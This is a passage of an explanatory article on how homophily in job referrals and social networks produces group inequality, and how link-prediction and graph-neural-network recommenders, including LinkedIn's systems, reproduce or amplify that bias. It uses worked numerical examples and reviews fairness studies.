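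The gap can become permanent if people must pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. Training is then less likely to pay off for the group with fewer referrals, so fewer of its members train and find work, which leaves fewer to refer the next generation. In one of the model's numerical examples, the gap disappears when training costs 1% of what a productive worker produces and becomes permanent when it costs 7.5%.

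Referrals also distort the data that employers collect. Firms have checked more of group A's employees before hiring them, so those employees are more productive on average, even though newcomers from both groups were equally able. In the example, 56.4% of group A's employees are productive, compared with 55.5% of group B's. The difference is small here, but anyone who judged the groups by their employees, or used a machine learning model to do so, would wrongly conclude that group A is more able.

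Bolte and colleagues suggest that a job platform could tell firms which applicants had already had a chance through a referral. In the example, firms could then hire all 95 people without a referral. Every productive newcomer would have a job, total output would rise from 84 to 100, and employment in group B would rise from 74 to 76. However, the platform would have to know about referrals made outside it, and it often would not.

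### When only the size of the groups differs

Okafor's model has no past gap to pass on. Majority and minority workers are equally able, equally likely to have a contact and initially employed in proportion to their numbers, and firms cannot see who belongs to which group. Each worker has the same bias ψ towards their own group. With ψ = 2/3, someone who meets a potential contact keeps that contact with probability 2/3 if they are from the same group and 1/3 if they are not. For a worker whose group makes up a share w of the labour force, the share of contacts from the same group is

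φ = wψ ÷ (wψ + (1 − w)(1 − ψ))

If the majority is two thirds of the labour force, φ, the share of referrals that go to a worker's own group, is 0.8 for majority workers and 0.5 for minority workers. The majority then receives 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 70% of referrals. The minority receives 30%, a tenth less than its share of the labour force. A minority that made up 20% of the labour force would receive 15.6% of referrals, over a fifth less than its share. Similarly, in the network growth models, a homophilous minority ends up with fewer ties per person.

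The result depends on how equal homophily is defined. If both groups instead sent the same fraction of referrals to their own members, say 80%, a minority of one third would receive 40% of all referrals, more than its share. Okafor states that the majority would still come out ahead under this definition, but the article's own formulas show the minority doing so. Okafor's reason for rejecting the definition is stronger. Someone who makes 99% of their referrals within their own group shows no bias if that group is 99% of the population, but extreme bias if it is 49%. Data on a real firm would be needed to show which kind of equality, if either, holds there.

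Okafor estimated the effect on pay by fitting the model to friendships in a nationally representative survey of American adolescents. The estimated gap in expected wages between Black and white workers was up to 3.2%. Okafor calls this a lower bound because the model leaves out prejudice and past inequality. The estimate is also based on school friendships, which may differ from the contacts who help adults find work.

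### When nobody prefers their own group

In the model of Dwork and colleagues, each person needs one opportunity, such as a job or a contract. Some people receive more than one and pass the extras to randomly chosen contacts. Contacts take time, so two people connect only if each expects the benefit to outweigh the time spent.

Suppose each member of a privileged group has a 50% chance of receiving two opportunities and otherwise receives none. In an unprivileged group of the same size, the chance is 10%. An opportunity is worth 1, and each contact subtracts 0.12 from both people's gains. A privileged person benefits from a contact when they have no opportunity and the contact has a spare. The expected gain from a privileged contact is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds 0.12. The expected gain from an unprivileged contact is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the privileged person declines. Two unprivileged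 people would each gain 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from connecting, which is also too little.

In a stable outcome, the privileged pair up with each other and everyone else stays unconnected. The network is completely segregated, although nobody cares about group membership. A privileged person's net expected benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.63 while an unprivileged person's stays at 0.10, so the ratio between the two grows from 5 to 6.3.

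A platform can change this outcome by recommending cross-group contacts, which Dwork and colleagues model as removing the cost of those contacts. If the platform recommends one unprivileged contact to each privileged person, both sides accept, because any benefit is now enough. With these numbers, nobody then wants to form another contact without a recommendation. Both people in a pair have an opportunity unless neither received any, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Everyone's expected benefit is therefore 0.55, up from an average of 0.365 across the two groups, because fewer spare opportunities go to people who already have one. However, the privileged would get 0.63 if the platform made no recommendations, so they might object.

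Dwork and colleagues prove more general versions of these results when initial inequality is large enough and contact costs lie within a certain range. In their simulations with one recommended contact per person, cross-group recommendations were certain to reduce inequality once the privileged group's initial prospects were more than about three times as good as the other group's. More recommendations did not always help, because too many contacts can send spare opportunities to the same person. The model also assumes that people always accept a recommended contact and pass on what they can. A manager who accepts a stranger's request and then ignores it would provide none of the benefit.

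### Who refers whom

Field studies can measure how strong homophily in referrals is in workplaces. Rubineau and Fernandez collected figures from three firms, comparing applicants referred by employees with applicants who had no referral. The applicants without referrals serve as a baseline, since some jobs attract more women than others regardless of who makes the referrals.

| Workplace | Women among applicants without a referral | Women among applicants referred by women | Women among applicants referred by men |
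|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre of a large bank | 65% | 75% | 56% |
| Manufacturer, entry-level jobs | 57% | 68% | 44% |
| High-tech firm, jobs above entry level | 37% | 49% | 26% |

Men at the call centre referred more women than men, but the share of women among their referrals was below the 65% baseline, which indicates homophily. At all three firms, employees of each gender shifted the mix of referrals towards their own gender by 9 to 13 percentage points. Three firms cannot represent the whole labour market, but the shift is similar in workplaces with very different proportions of women.

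Homophily in referrals may have a modest long-run effect on a workforce's gender mix. Rubineau and Fernandez built a model in which employees of both genders refer equally often. Suppose the share of women is 10 points higher among women's referrals than among other applicants, and 10 points lower among men's. If half of all applicants come through referrals and women are 37% of the others, the model implies that the workforce settles at 35.6% women. If all applicants came through referrals, it would settle at about 34%. At this level of homophily, referrals push the workforce further from an even gender balance but do not segregate a mixed firm.

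How often each group makes referrals also matters. At the call centre, 25.7% of women and 21.4% of men referred at least one applicant. The manufacturer had no clear gender difference, but its Black, Asian and Hispanic employees referred more often than its white employees. Rubineau and Fernandez cite a study of two job categories in which employees hired through referrals were about four times as likely as other employees to refer someone. Under their model, women in the 37% firm could offset the effect of homophily by referring about 1.7 times as often as men. Employers can try to raise referral rates among underrepresented employees by asking them for referrals or rewarding those who make them.

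### Referrals between doctors

Patient referrals provide better evidence on pay, because American records show who referred each patient and what the specialist earned. Zeltzer (2017), in *Gender Homophily in Referral Networks*, analysed 100 million referrals among about half a million physicians in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people 65 and over. Medicare pays fixed rates, so differences in earnings reflect the amount of work.

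Female doctors sent 19% of their referrals to women and male doctors sent 15%. This gap could arise without any preference if female doctors work in hospitals or fields with more female specialists. Zeltzer therefore compared the specialist each doctor chose with others available nearby, accounting for distance, experience, shared institutions and medical school. Among otherwise similar specialists, doctors were 10% more likely to choose one of their own gender. Most of this homophily comes from choice rather than exposure, as the previous section uses those terms.

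In this estimate, male and female doctors favor their own gender to a similar degree, but men make up 75% of the referring doctors. If a doctor is 1.1 times as likely to choose a specialist of the same gender, demand for a male specialist is proportional to 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 = 1.075, and demand for a similar female specialist to 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 1.025. Demand for women is therefore about 5% lower. Demand for men and women would be equal if half of the referring doctors were women, even with the same bias.

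Women in Zeltzer's sample earned roughly half as much from Medicare as men did. Specialty, experience and other personal characteristics accounted for half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale). Biased referrals accounted for about 15% of the rest, or about 7.5% of the total. In a separate test, male specialists earned more and female specialists less when men handled more of the primary care nearby, which supports the idea that referrals affect pay. The study does not establish why doctors refer as they do. Zeltzer notes that they may simply know colleagues of their own gender better, which would still reduce women's earnings.

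### The LinkedIn experiments

Professional networks use software to select which possible contacts people see. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used experiments on LinkedIn's "People You May Know" list to test whether these suggestions affect people's careers. They focused on weak ties, which are acquaintances rather than close contacts. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, LinkedIn's engineers had randomly varied how many weak and strong ties the list suggested to different users. They judged the strength of a tie by the proportion of contacts that two people shared.

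Random assignment matters because people who seek out new acquaintances may be more ambitious or already looking for work. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which they formed 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. Weak ties helped people change jobs, but the effect was not proportional to how weak a tie was. MIT News reports that the advantage of weak ties applied particularly in more digital industries.

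These experiments show that changing a recommendation algorithm can alter who gets jobs. They do not test the effect of homophily, because the engineers varied the strength of ties, not whether the ties crossed between groups. A weak tie can still join two men who went to the same university. To learn whether cross-group recommendations reduce inequality, as Dwork and colleagues' model predicts, a platform would have to vary those recommendations at random and compare the groups' careers.

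### How hiring data reach a model

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed accounts of the graphs behind its recommendations. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LinkSAGE*, describe a graph neural network that matches members to jobs, and the company may have changed the system since. The graph has about 1 billion members and 50 million jobs, along with nodes for companies, job titles, skills and positions (a position is a title at a particular company). The main types of link could each carry the results of past homophily into the model:

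| Type of link | Number | How past homophily could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Member to title | 1 billion | Friends and relatives steer people towards the same occupations |
| Member to company | 966 million | Colleagues who referred people like themselves now share an employer with them |
| Member to position | 139 million | The same, for a particular role at that employer |
| Member to skill | 1.2 billion | People learn some skills on jobs they found through contacts |
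| Member saved, clicked on or applied for a job | 2.7 billion | Groups hear about different jobs and apply for them |
| Recruiter contacted a member | 26 million | Recruiters may prefer people who resemble current staff |

The right-hand column lists possible effects, not measured ones. The link types listed in LinkSAGE don't include direct links between members, so friendships can affect this graph only by influencing careers, applications and recruiters' choices.

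Suppose a software firm hired mostly men because its employees referred their friends. Those men have links to the company and its software positions. If recruiters elsewhere like to approach people from that firm, the men gain links to recruiters too. A woman with the same skills who never heard about the vacancies has none of these links. Her embedding can therefore differ from the men's even if the model has no data on gender, and the model may rank her lower for similar jobs.

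Links to skills could help a woman who has the same skills as men. Liu and colleagues added these links because the first version of their graph had too few connections, and this improved the model's recall (the share of relevant jobs it found) by 1.5% in tests on past data. But members list 17 or 18 skills, and the graph keeps only those that another model ranks as most relevant, an average of 1.2 per member. Much of the information about a person therefore comes from employers, titles and past behaviour.

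The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias. LinkedIn's Top Applicant Jobs, a product for paying members, uses a model that predicts whether recruiters will respond to an application, with the aim of increasing how often they do. If recruiters favour candidates who resemble the people they already employ, a more accurate model will reproduce that preference more faithfully. This saves applicants time on applications that would fail, but it also steers them away from employers who have overlooked their group.

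*LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader LinkedIn system that also recommends people, posts and advertisements. Its graph connects members to each other, for example when one has repeatedly reacted to another's posts, so homophily in whom people read and respond to can enter the graph directly. The graph had up to 100 billion nodes and several hundred billion links in 2024.

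The LiGNN system also adds artificial links between members. Many members have too few links for the model to learn much about them, so the system connects those in the bottom 30% by number of outgoing links to highly active members in the top 10% with similar profile text. It works best with about 50 such links per person. This could help minority members, who often have fewer ties. But if few people in the top 10% come from the minority, it could also make predictions about minority members depend on the behaviour of majority members. Where profiles differ between groups, the artificial links might instead stay mostly within groups. Borisyuk and colleagues' description of the method does not include the data needed to tell which effect is larger.

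### Evidence of bias in deployed recommenders

Liu and colleagues tested LinkSAGE by giving randomly chosen users recommendations with and without the graph neural network. On LinkedIn's main list of recommended jobs, it increased applications that matched a job's requirements by 2.2% and reduced the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications by 6%. Among members LinkedIn had little data on, matching applications rose by 3.2% for casual job seekers and 2.6% for urgent ones. They describe this as an improvement in equity, but they compare people by how actively they look for work and report no results by gender or ethnicity. A system could serve inactive members better while widening the gap between men and women.

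In *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (2019), Fawaz, who led technical work on job recommendations at LinkedIn, warns that a model can infer gender from other data and learn to repeat existing differences in hiring. Its recommendations could then reinforce those differences. The article cites lower hiring rates for women in engineering and leadership. These rates are evidence of inequality in the labour market, but the article does not measure whether LinkedIn's recommendations made that inequality better or worse.

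The work by LinkedIn's engineers discussed here therefore contains little direct evidence of group bias in deployed graph-based job recommenders, and the studies of referrals cannot substitute for it. Auditors would need to compare the jobs recommended to men and women with similar qualifications and interests. To find out how much homophily contributes, they would also have to retrain the model without certain links, such as those to past employers or from recruiters, and check whether any gap between men's and women's recommendations changed. Ordinary usage records would not be enough because, as Fawaz notes, they contain clicks and applications only for jobs the platform displayed.

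## How link prediction turns homophily into biased recommendations

A platform that suggests new contacts scores pairs of people, and most methods base the scores on the links around each pair. In a homophilous network, few of those links cross between groups, so cross-group pairs tend to get lower scores even if the method has no data on group membership.

The calculations below show the effect in the 100-person example network. They assume that links fall at random within each kind of pair, so two majority members are linked with probability 12.8%, two minority members with probability 10.5%, and a member of each group with probability 4.7%.

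### Counting common contacts

One of the oldest link prediction methods scores a pair of people by the number of contacts they share. Suppose Anna, from the majority, and Ben, from the minority, both know Carla. Carla belongs to one of the two groups, so her tie to either Anna or Ben must cross group lines. Every contact shared by a cross-group pair therefore depends on exactly one cross-group tie, and homophily makes such ties scarce. Two majority members can share a majority contact without a cross-group tie.

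A majority pair can share any of the 78 other majority members, each with probability 0.128 × 0.128, or any of the 20 minority members, each with probability 0.047 × 0.047. That gives 1.33 common contacts on average. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Kind of pair | Average number of common contacts | Share of pairs with at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Majority–majority | 1.33 | 14.7% |
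| Minority–minority | 0.38 | 0.6% |
| Cross-group | 0.57 | 2.0% |

If the 500 links were independent of group membership, every kind of pair would average 1.0 common contacts. Homophily reduces the average for cross-group pairs by almost half. Their disadvantage is larger at the top of the ranking, where recommendations come from. Majority pairs average 2.3 times as many common contacts as cross-group pairs, but they are about seven times as likely to have three or more.

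Pairs of minority members get the lowest scores because minority members have few ties. The dyadic parity gap hides this because it only compares same-group with cross-group pairs, and *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) identifies this as one of the measure's weaknesses.

### Embeddings from random walks

Common contacts cannot distinguish between two people three steps apart and two people ten steps apart, since both pairs score zero. Random-walk methods look further. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, start many short walks from each person, moving at every step to a contact of the current person. They then choose embeddings that make the people met on a walk as predictable as possible from the person at its start. If f(u) is the embedding of person u, the probability of meeting person n is

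P(n given u) = exp(f(n) · f(u)) ÷ (the sum of exp(f(v) · f(u)) over every person v)

The dot stands for the dot product, which scores two embeddings as described earlier. People who often appear on each other's walks get similar embeddings and a high score.

A walk from a majority member of the example network goes to another majority member 91.5% of the time. This is partly because the majority is larger, but the walk is also more likely to reach a given majority member (1.16%) than a given minority member (0.42%). To match this ratio of 2.7, training has to make the score of a pair of majority members higher than that of a mixed pair by about 1, the natural logarithm of 2.7. A walk from a minority member is 2.2 times as likely to reach a given minority member as a given majority member.

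The effect fades with every further step, at a speed that depends on assortativity. If a group holds a share a of all link-ends and assortativity is r, a walk that started in the group is in the group again after t steps with probability

a + (1 − a) × rᵗ

In the example, the assortativity r is 0.26. A walk that starts at a minority member is in the minority group 35% of the time after one step and 18% after two, close to the 11.5% expected by chance. With two equal groups and an assortativity of 0.8, a walk would be in its starting group 66% of the time after five steps. The formula assumes that only group membership affects where the walk goes. Real groups contain families, teams and school classes, which keep a walk near its starting point for longer.

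Grover and Leskovec's method also has settings that control how far the walks stray from their starting point. Walks that range widely place members of the same community close together. Walks that stay near the start tend to capture a person's role, so two people who are each the hub of a different department can get similar embeddings even if they are not connected. How much Node2Vec lowers the scores of cross-group pairs therefore depends on its settings as well as on the network.

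### Graph neural networks with a dot-product score

A graph convolutional network is a graph neural network that combines neighbours' data using fixed weights based on how many ties people have. In *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, Kipf (2016) used one to compute embeddings and scored each pair by the dot product of its two embeddings. Later studies of link prediction often adopt this design.

In a very simple case, this design amounts to counting common contacts. Suppose that everyone starts with data unrelated to anyone else's, and that the model replaces each person's list with the plain average of their contacts' lists. The score of a pair is then

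score = (number of common contacts) ÷ (first person's ties × second person's ties)

For people with an average number of ties, this gives 0.0108 for a majority pair, 0.0113 for a minority pair and 0.0089 for a cross-group pair. Dividing by the number of ties corrects for minority members having few ties, but not for the shortage of links between the groups.

Further rounds of averaging can make the separation sharper. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024), in *Networked Inequality*, studied the common version in which a contact's data enter with weight 1 ÷ √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two people's numbers of ties. They proved that in a strongly segregated network whose groups are well connected inside, the weight of person j's data in person i's embedding approaches

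√(i's ties within the group × j's ties within the group) ÷ (the sum of everyone's ties within the group)

if the two belong to the same group, and zero if they do not. The embeddings of a cross-group pair then contain data from two separate sets of people. Inside a group, the score grows with the number of ties, so someone with four times as many ties within the group scores twice as high with the same partner. The proof does not cover a network like the example, where minority members have more ties outside their group than inside it.

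Training further penalizes cross-group pairs. Developers often train a model on the known links and an equal number of unlinked pairs drawn at random. In the example, 75 of the 500 links are cross-group, as would be about 171 of the 500 unlinked pairs. Links therefore make up 30% of the cross-group pairs in the training data and 56% of the same-group pairs, so any clue that two people belong to different groups becomes evidence against a link.

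Removing the sensitive attribute from the data does not remove such clues, because under homophily the links can encode that attribute (Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary, *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs*, 2022). *FairEGM* (2022) plots embeddings from a model like Kipf's, and people with the same sensitive attribute lie closer together. In *DeBayes*, Buyl and De Bie (2020) found a similar separation between liberal and conservative blogs with a different embedding method. When they gave the method the link patterns between the two camps as separate information, the separation disappeared, which suggests that the embeddings had been storing those patterns.

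### Reproduction and amplification

A model that reproduces the example network exactly has a dyadic parity gap of 8 points. A model given only the group link rates scores every same-group pair at 12.7% and every cross-group pair at 4.7%. These scores are correct on average, and their gap is still 8 points. But if the platform recommends the 500 highest-scoring pairs, all of them are same-group, and the gap rises to about 15 points.

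| Model | Same-group pairs recommended | Cross-group pairs recommended | Dyadic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the network | 425 (12.7%) | 75 (4.7%) | 8 points |
| Pairs with at least three common contacts | 467 (13.9%) | 32 (2.0%) | 12 points |
| Group link rates only, top 500 | 500 (14.9%) | 0 (0%) | 15 points |

The counts cover all pairs, including those already linked. If the model in the last row had separate rates for majority and minority pairs, all 500 recommendations would go to majority pairs.

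The amplification in the last row comes partly from ranking. Platforms show the highest-scoring candidates, whereas a lottery that recommended each pair with a probability equal to its score would keep the gap at 8 points on average. Amplification also comes from a lack of information, because a model that uses only group link rates cannot identify the 75 cross-group pairs that have a link. With better data on individuals, the results would be closer to the first row and amplification would shrink. This is one reason to measure amplification in each system instead of assuming it.

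The parity gap can also depend on whether researchers compute it from scores or from a final list. Buyl and De Bie define it as a difference in average predicted probabilities, which would give 8 points for the model in the last row. They report differences among the top-scoring pairs separately.

For dot-product scores, *FairWire* (2024) derives an upper limit on the gap. The limit is lowest when minority and majority members have the same average number of minority contacts and the same average number of majority contacts. The example network is far from this, since minority members average 2 minority contacts and 3.75 majority contacts, while majority members average 0.9 and 10.1.

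Studies have found that trained models can reproduce the group patterns in a network and can also strengthen them. *k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026) measured how unequal two groups' access to each other was at each distance, from direct contacts to people several steps apart. It did this for several networks, including political blogs and friendships on two social platforms, and for the predictions of Node2Vec, a graph convolutional network and a similar model called GraphSAGE. The distances with the most inequality in the network mostly had the most in the predictions too. This indicates that the models reproduce the network's pattern, but doesn't show whether they strengthen it. In simulations in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), repeated Node2Vec recommendations kept raising the share of same-group links when both groups were homophilous.

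### The synthetic networks of Marey and colleagues

Real networks with recorded gender or ethnicity are scarce, and they differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of homophily in them. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *TopoFair*, a paper they later retitled *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, generated thousands of artificial networks instead. Their generator adds one person at a time, with preferential attachment. The chance that a newcomer links to person v is proportional to

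(v's number of ties) + (e^β − 1 if v belongs to the newcomer's group, otherwise 0)

The parameter β sets the strength of homophily. At β = 2, members of a newcomer's own group get a bonus equal to 6.4 ties, so the newcomer is about as likely to choose a member of their own group with 6 ties as an outsider with 12. Unlike the homophily weight in Karimi and colleagues' model, this bonus is a fixed amount, so it matters less for people who already have many ties.

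Marey and colleagues adapted the generator to three real networks, which they call use cases:

| Use case | Real network | Groups | Size | Assortativity, real and synthetic | Average ties, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Links between political blogs | Left and right | 1,222 | 0.81 and 0.82 | 27.4 and 28.6 |
| Friendship | Facebook friendships | Gender | 1,034 | 0.06 and 0.06 | 52 and 33 |
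| Collab | Joint papers on the research archive HAL, 2017–2022 | Gender, inferred from names | 860 | 0.10 and 0.08 | 6.1 and 6.5 |

In the Opinion case, every new link follows the formula, and the number of links per newcomer varies at random around a set average. In the other two, the formula selects only the newcomer's first contact, called the "anchor", and the remaining links depend on who is close to the anchor. Collab newcomers link only to the anchor's direct contacts. Friendship newcomers can link to anyone, but the anchor's direct contacts have a weight of 1,000, people two steps away a weight of 2, and everyone else a weight of 1. Friendship newcomers also make more links if their anchor is popular. Linking through an anchor is a form of triadic closure, and here newcomers do not favour their own group among the anchor's contacts.

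The synthetic networks closely match the real ones in assortativity, but the fitted Friendship network has over a third fewer ties per person than the original.

With these settings fixed, Marey and colleagues varied the balance between the groups and the strength of homophily over 32 values each, which gave 1,024 networks per use case. They trained three models on each network: a graph convolutional network, Node2Vec, and singular value decomposition, which compresses the table of all links into short embeddings. They hid a fifth of the links, had each model suggest ten new contacts per person, and repeated this with five random splits. Accuracy generally rose with homophily. The suggestions also became more unfair as homophily increased, and as the groups became more imbalanced.

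### How much assortativity accounts for

To find out which features of a network go with unfair suggestions, Marey and colleagues described each network by 14 measures. One is assortativity. Others compare the two groups' average number of ties, their distance from everyone else, or the mix of people around them. The last of these, heterogeneity, scores a person's contacts as

1 − 2 × |share of contacts from one group − ½|

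which is 1 for an even mix and 0 if all contacts belong to one group. In the 100-person network it would be about 0.17 for a majority member with typical contacts and 0.70 for a minority member.

They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the parity and equal opportunity gaps from the 14 measures. The forests' R-squared, the share of the variation in the gaps that they account for, was between 0.91 and 1.0. Forests that used only assortativity reached 81% to 97% of that R-squared.

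These figures support the view that homophily is the main source of the gaps in these networks, but there are several reasons for caution about their size:

- Within a use case, only two settings and chance distinguish the networks. Any measures that reveal the two settings will predict the gaps well, whether or not they cause them.
- Marey and colleagues do not state whether they calculated R-squared on networks that the forests had not seen in training. A random forest can fit its own training data almost perfectly.
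- The share that assortativity accounts for depends on how widely it varies. The real Friendship and Collab networks have assortativities of 0.06 and 0.10, while the synthetic ones include much more segregated networks. Among real networks that all had mild gender homophily, other differences could matter more.
- Assortativity also depends on group sizes, as Karimi and Oliveira showed, and Marey and colleagues varied those sizes. Some of what it accounts for may be the effect of having a small minority.

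The first version of the paper used non-negative matrix factorisation, another way of compressing the table of links, in place of the graph convolutional network. Its R-squared values ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Assortativity alone reached 74% to 86% of R-squared in the Collab case, but only 4% to 24% in the Friendship case. For Node2Vec on Friendship networks, the figure was 4%, compared with at least 81% in the revised version. Such a large change for the same method and use case suggests that the result is sensitive to the experimental setup, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for real friendship networks.

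### When assortativity is held constant

Marey and colleagues also tested six methods designed to make link prediction fairer, on 256 networks per use case. After removing the influence of assortativity, they found that other structural differences were still associated with unfair suggestions. The effects of these differences on the parity gap were consistent across methods and use cases, while those on the equal opportunity gap varied in direction.

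The first version divided the Friendship networks into those with low and high assortativity. Within each set, it compared networks that differed in one other respect: heterogeneity, the spread of ties within each group, or how evenly random walks would spread information to the groups. Across the five methods tested, the parity score changed by 22% to 65%, and the equal opportunity score changed by 7% or less.

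In a principal component analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together, assortativity varied mostly with the average distance between the two groups. It had little relation to the component that combined differences in number of ties and closeness to others. Two networks can therefore be equally segregated even if minority members are well connected in one and marginal in the other. A correction aimed only at homophily could reduce the gap in the first network but leave much of it in the second.

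All of this evidence comes from networks with two groups and mutual links. With several ethnic groups, a model could recommend many links between two of them and almost none to a third, which a single comparison of same-group with cross-group pairs would miss. The evidence also leaves out platforms where minority users follow well-known majority users who do not follow them back. Marey and colleagues leave attributes with more than two values, and combinations of attributes, to future work.

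### Whether the gap is more than accurate prediction

A more basic objection to using the parity gap as evidence of bias is that accurate prediction on a homophilous network produces a gap almost by definition. Buyl and De Bie note that if men in a social network have more links among themselves, a perfect predictor will predict more links between men, and that in some applications people would not consider this discriminatory. The finding that assortativity predicts the parity gap therefore partly reflects accurate models reproducing the patterns in their data.

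The equal opportunity gap avoids this problem, because a perfect predictor recovers every hidden link and has a gap of zero. In the table of three models above, the exact copy has a gap of 0. The rule of three common contacts recovers 13.9% of same-group links and 2.0% of cross-group links, a gap of 12 points. The model with only the group rates recovers 14.9% of same-group links and no cross-group links, a gap of 15 points. When the gap is positive, the model is missing cross-group ties that exist, which harms even users who only want to find people they already know.

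Such gaps appear in real networks too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FairLP*, tested six methods, including common contacts and Node2Vec, on three networks divided by gender:

| Network | People | Minority | Link rate, same-gender pairs | Link rate, cross-gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ | 4,417 | Women, 33% | 1.7% | 0.53% |
| Facebook | 1,050 | Men, 44% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| DBLP (joint papers in computer science) | 10,000 | Women, 22% | 0.096% | 0.034% |

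Each method was trained on 60% of the links and tested on the rest. Every method did worse on cross-gender links in every network. The equal opportunity gap was between 19 and 30 points, and the parity gap between 18 and 30. The parity gaps are far larger than the differences in link rates in the table, which are about 4 points at most. This does not prove that the methods amplified those differences, because the test pairs probably contained a much higher proportion of links than the full networks do.

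These results show that the methods fail more often on real cross-gender ties, but not that they treat cross-gender pairs worse than the evidence warrants. The model with only the group rates has accurate scores for both kinds of pair, yet it has the largest equal opportunity gap of the three. When information is incomplete and every pair has to reach the same cut-off, a predictor will usually miss a larger share of the true links among the kind of pair with the lower link rate. Equal opportunity therefore removes the circularity for a perfect predictor, but only partly for the imperfect ones that platforms use.

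A poor model can also have a gap of zero. One that recommended 500 pairs at random would recover about 10% of each kind of link.

Li and colleagues tested whether unequal link rates cause the gaps by adding cross-gender links to the training data and removing same-gender ones until the two rates were equal. Depending on the method and network, this reduced the parity gap by 3% to 67% and the equal opportunity gap by 3% to 51%. This is stronger evidence than their statistical test of causal direction, which relies on assumptions about the data and cannot rule out a third factor.

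A large part of the gap remained in most cases, possibly because Li and colleagues added and removed links between people with few common contacts, to keep the network's structure as intact as possible. This leaves the close-knit same-gender clusters in place, and a method that counts common contacts or follows random walks will still find them.

Hidden links also test a model only on ties that formed. If two people would have worked well together but never met, a model that does not recommend them to each other loses no accuracy and does not increase the equal opportunity gap.

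## How neighbours' data bias predictions about individuals

Lenders and recruiters usually want a prediction about one person, not a pair of people. A graph neural network bases this prediction partly on data about the person's contacts. If most of those contacts belong to the person's own group, the data also contain information about that group.

### One layer at a time

Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, call each round of combining a person's data with the contacts' data a layer. Suppose a lender's model has one layer and uses only the number of missed payments in the past year, and training has produced this rule:

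score = 1.5 − 0.8 × (own missed payments) − 0.6 × (contacts' average)

An applicant who missed no payments, but whose four contacts missed 2, 3, 1 and 2 (an average of 2), scores 1.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.3. The logistic formula converts this score to a 57% chance of repayment. An applicant with the same clean record whose contacts also missed no payments scores 1.5, which converts to 82%. A lender with a cut-off of 60% would refuse the first applicant and accept the second.

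Graph convolutional networks instead average the person's own data together with their contacts' data. The refused applicant's average would then be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 missed payments, and their own clean record would have only a fifth of the weight.

### Label homophily and group homophily

Data about a person's contacts help predict an outcome for that person if people tend to have ties with others who share that outcome. Researchers call this tendency label homophily, because the outcome is the label that the model predicts. Homophily by group is distinct from label homophily but can produce it.

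Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, 70% of A and 50% of B would repay a loan, and 85% of everyone's ties are within their own group. Suppose also that, within each group, people choose contacts without regard to repayment. On average, 67% of an A member's contacts would repay (0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50%), compared with 53% of a B member's contacts, whether or not that B member would repay.

In this network, 53.4% of links join two people with the same outcome, slightly more than the 52% expected by chance. The excess comes entirely from homophily by group, but a model can still use it. As people have more contacts, their contacts' repayment records distinguish A from B more reliably, and the predictions approach 70% for everyone in A and 50% for everyone in B. These predictions are more accurate on average than predicting 60% for everyone. But a lender who approves anyone above 60% would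 accept all of A and none of B, even though half of B would repay.

If ties also depend on repayment itself, the contacts' record does contain information about the individual. The average mixes this with information about the group, and ordinary training does not separate the two because it optimizes only for accuracy.

Dai and Wang assembled three networks that later studies often reuse. Two are samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the model predicts users' field of work and the sensitive attribute is region. The third links about 400 NBA players through Twitter. The model predicts whether a player earns more than the median, and the sensitive attribute is nationality (US or overseas).

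In one of the Pokec samples, Pokec-n, 96% of links join users from the same region, compared with 59% expected from the sizes of the groups. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 75% of Pokec-n's links join users with the same label. A network can also be homophilous by group but heterophilous by outcome. Among the basketball players, 73% of links join players of the same nationality (61% expected), but only 40% join two players on the same side of the median salary.

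### How averaging reveals a withheld attribute

As in link prediction, a model can learn group membership from the network even without the sensitive attribute, a risk that *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also describes. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and some other feature, such as years at the current address, has mean a in group A and mean b in group B, with standard deviation σ in both. Each person has d contacts, and a share h of them belong to the person's own group.

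The contacts of an A member then average ha + (1 − h)b, and those of a B member average hb + (1 − h)a. The difference between the groups becomes

(2h − 1) × (a − b)

This is smaller than the original difference unless every tie is within a group. But averaging also reduces the random variation between individuals, from σ to σ ÷ √d, if the contacts' values are otherwise independent. How easily someone can tell the groups apart depends on the difference relative to the variation, and averaging multiplies that ratio by

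(2h − 1) × √d

The table shows how often someone could correctly guess a person's group from one feature, if the feature follows a bell curve and the groups initially differ on it by half a standard deviation.

| Number used for the guess | Multiplier | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own value | 1 | 60% |
| Average of 10 contacts, h = 0.6 | 0.63 | 56% |
| Average of 10 contacts, h = 0.85 | 2.2 | 71% |
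| Average of 50 contacts, h = 0.6 | 1.4 | 64% |
| Average of 50 contacts, h = 0.85 | 4.9 | 89% |

At h = 0.85, three contacts are enough for the average to reveal more than the person's own value. At h = 0.6, it takes more than 25 contacts. A second layer can reveal even more. With h = 0.85 and 10 contacts per person, it raises the share of correct guesses from 71% to about 81%, if a person's contacts share no other contacts.

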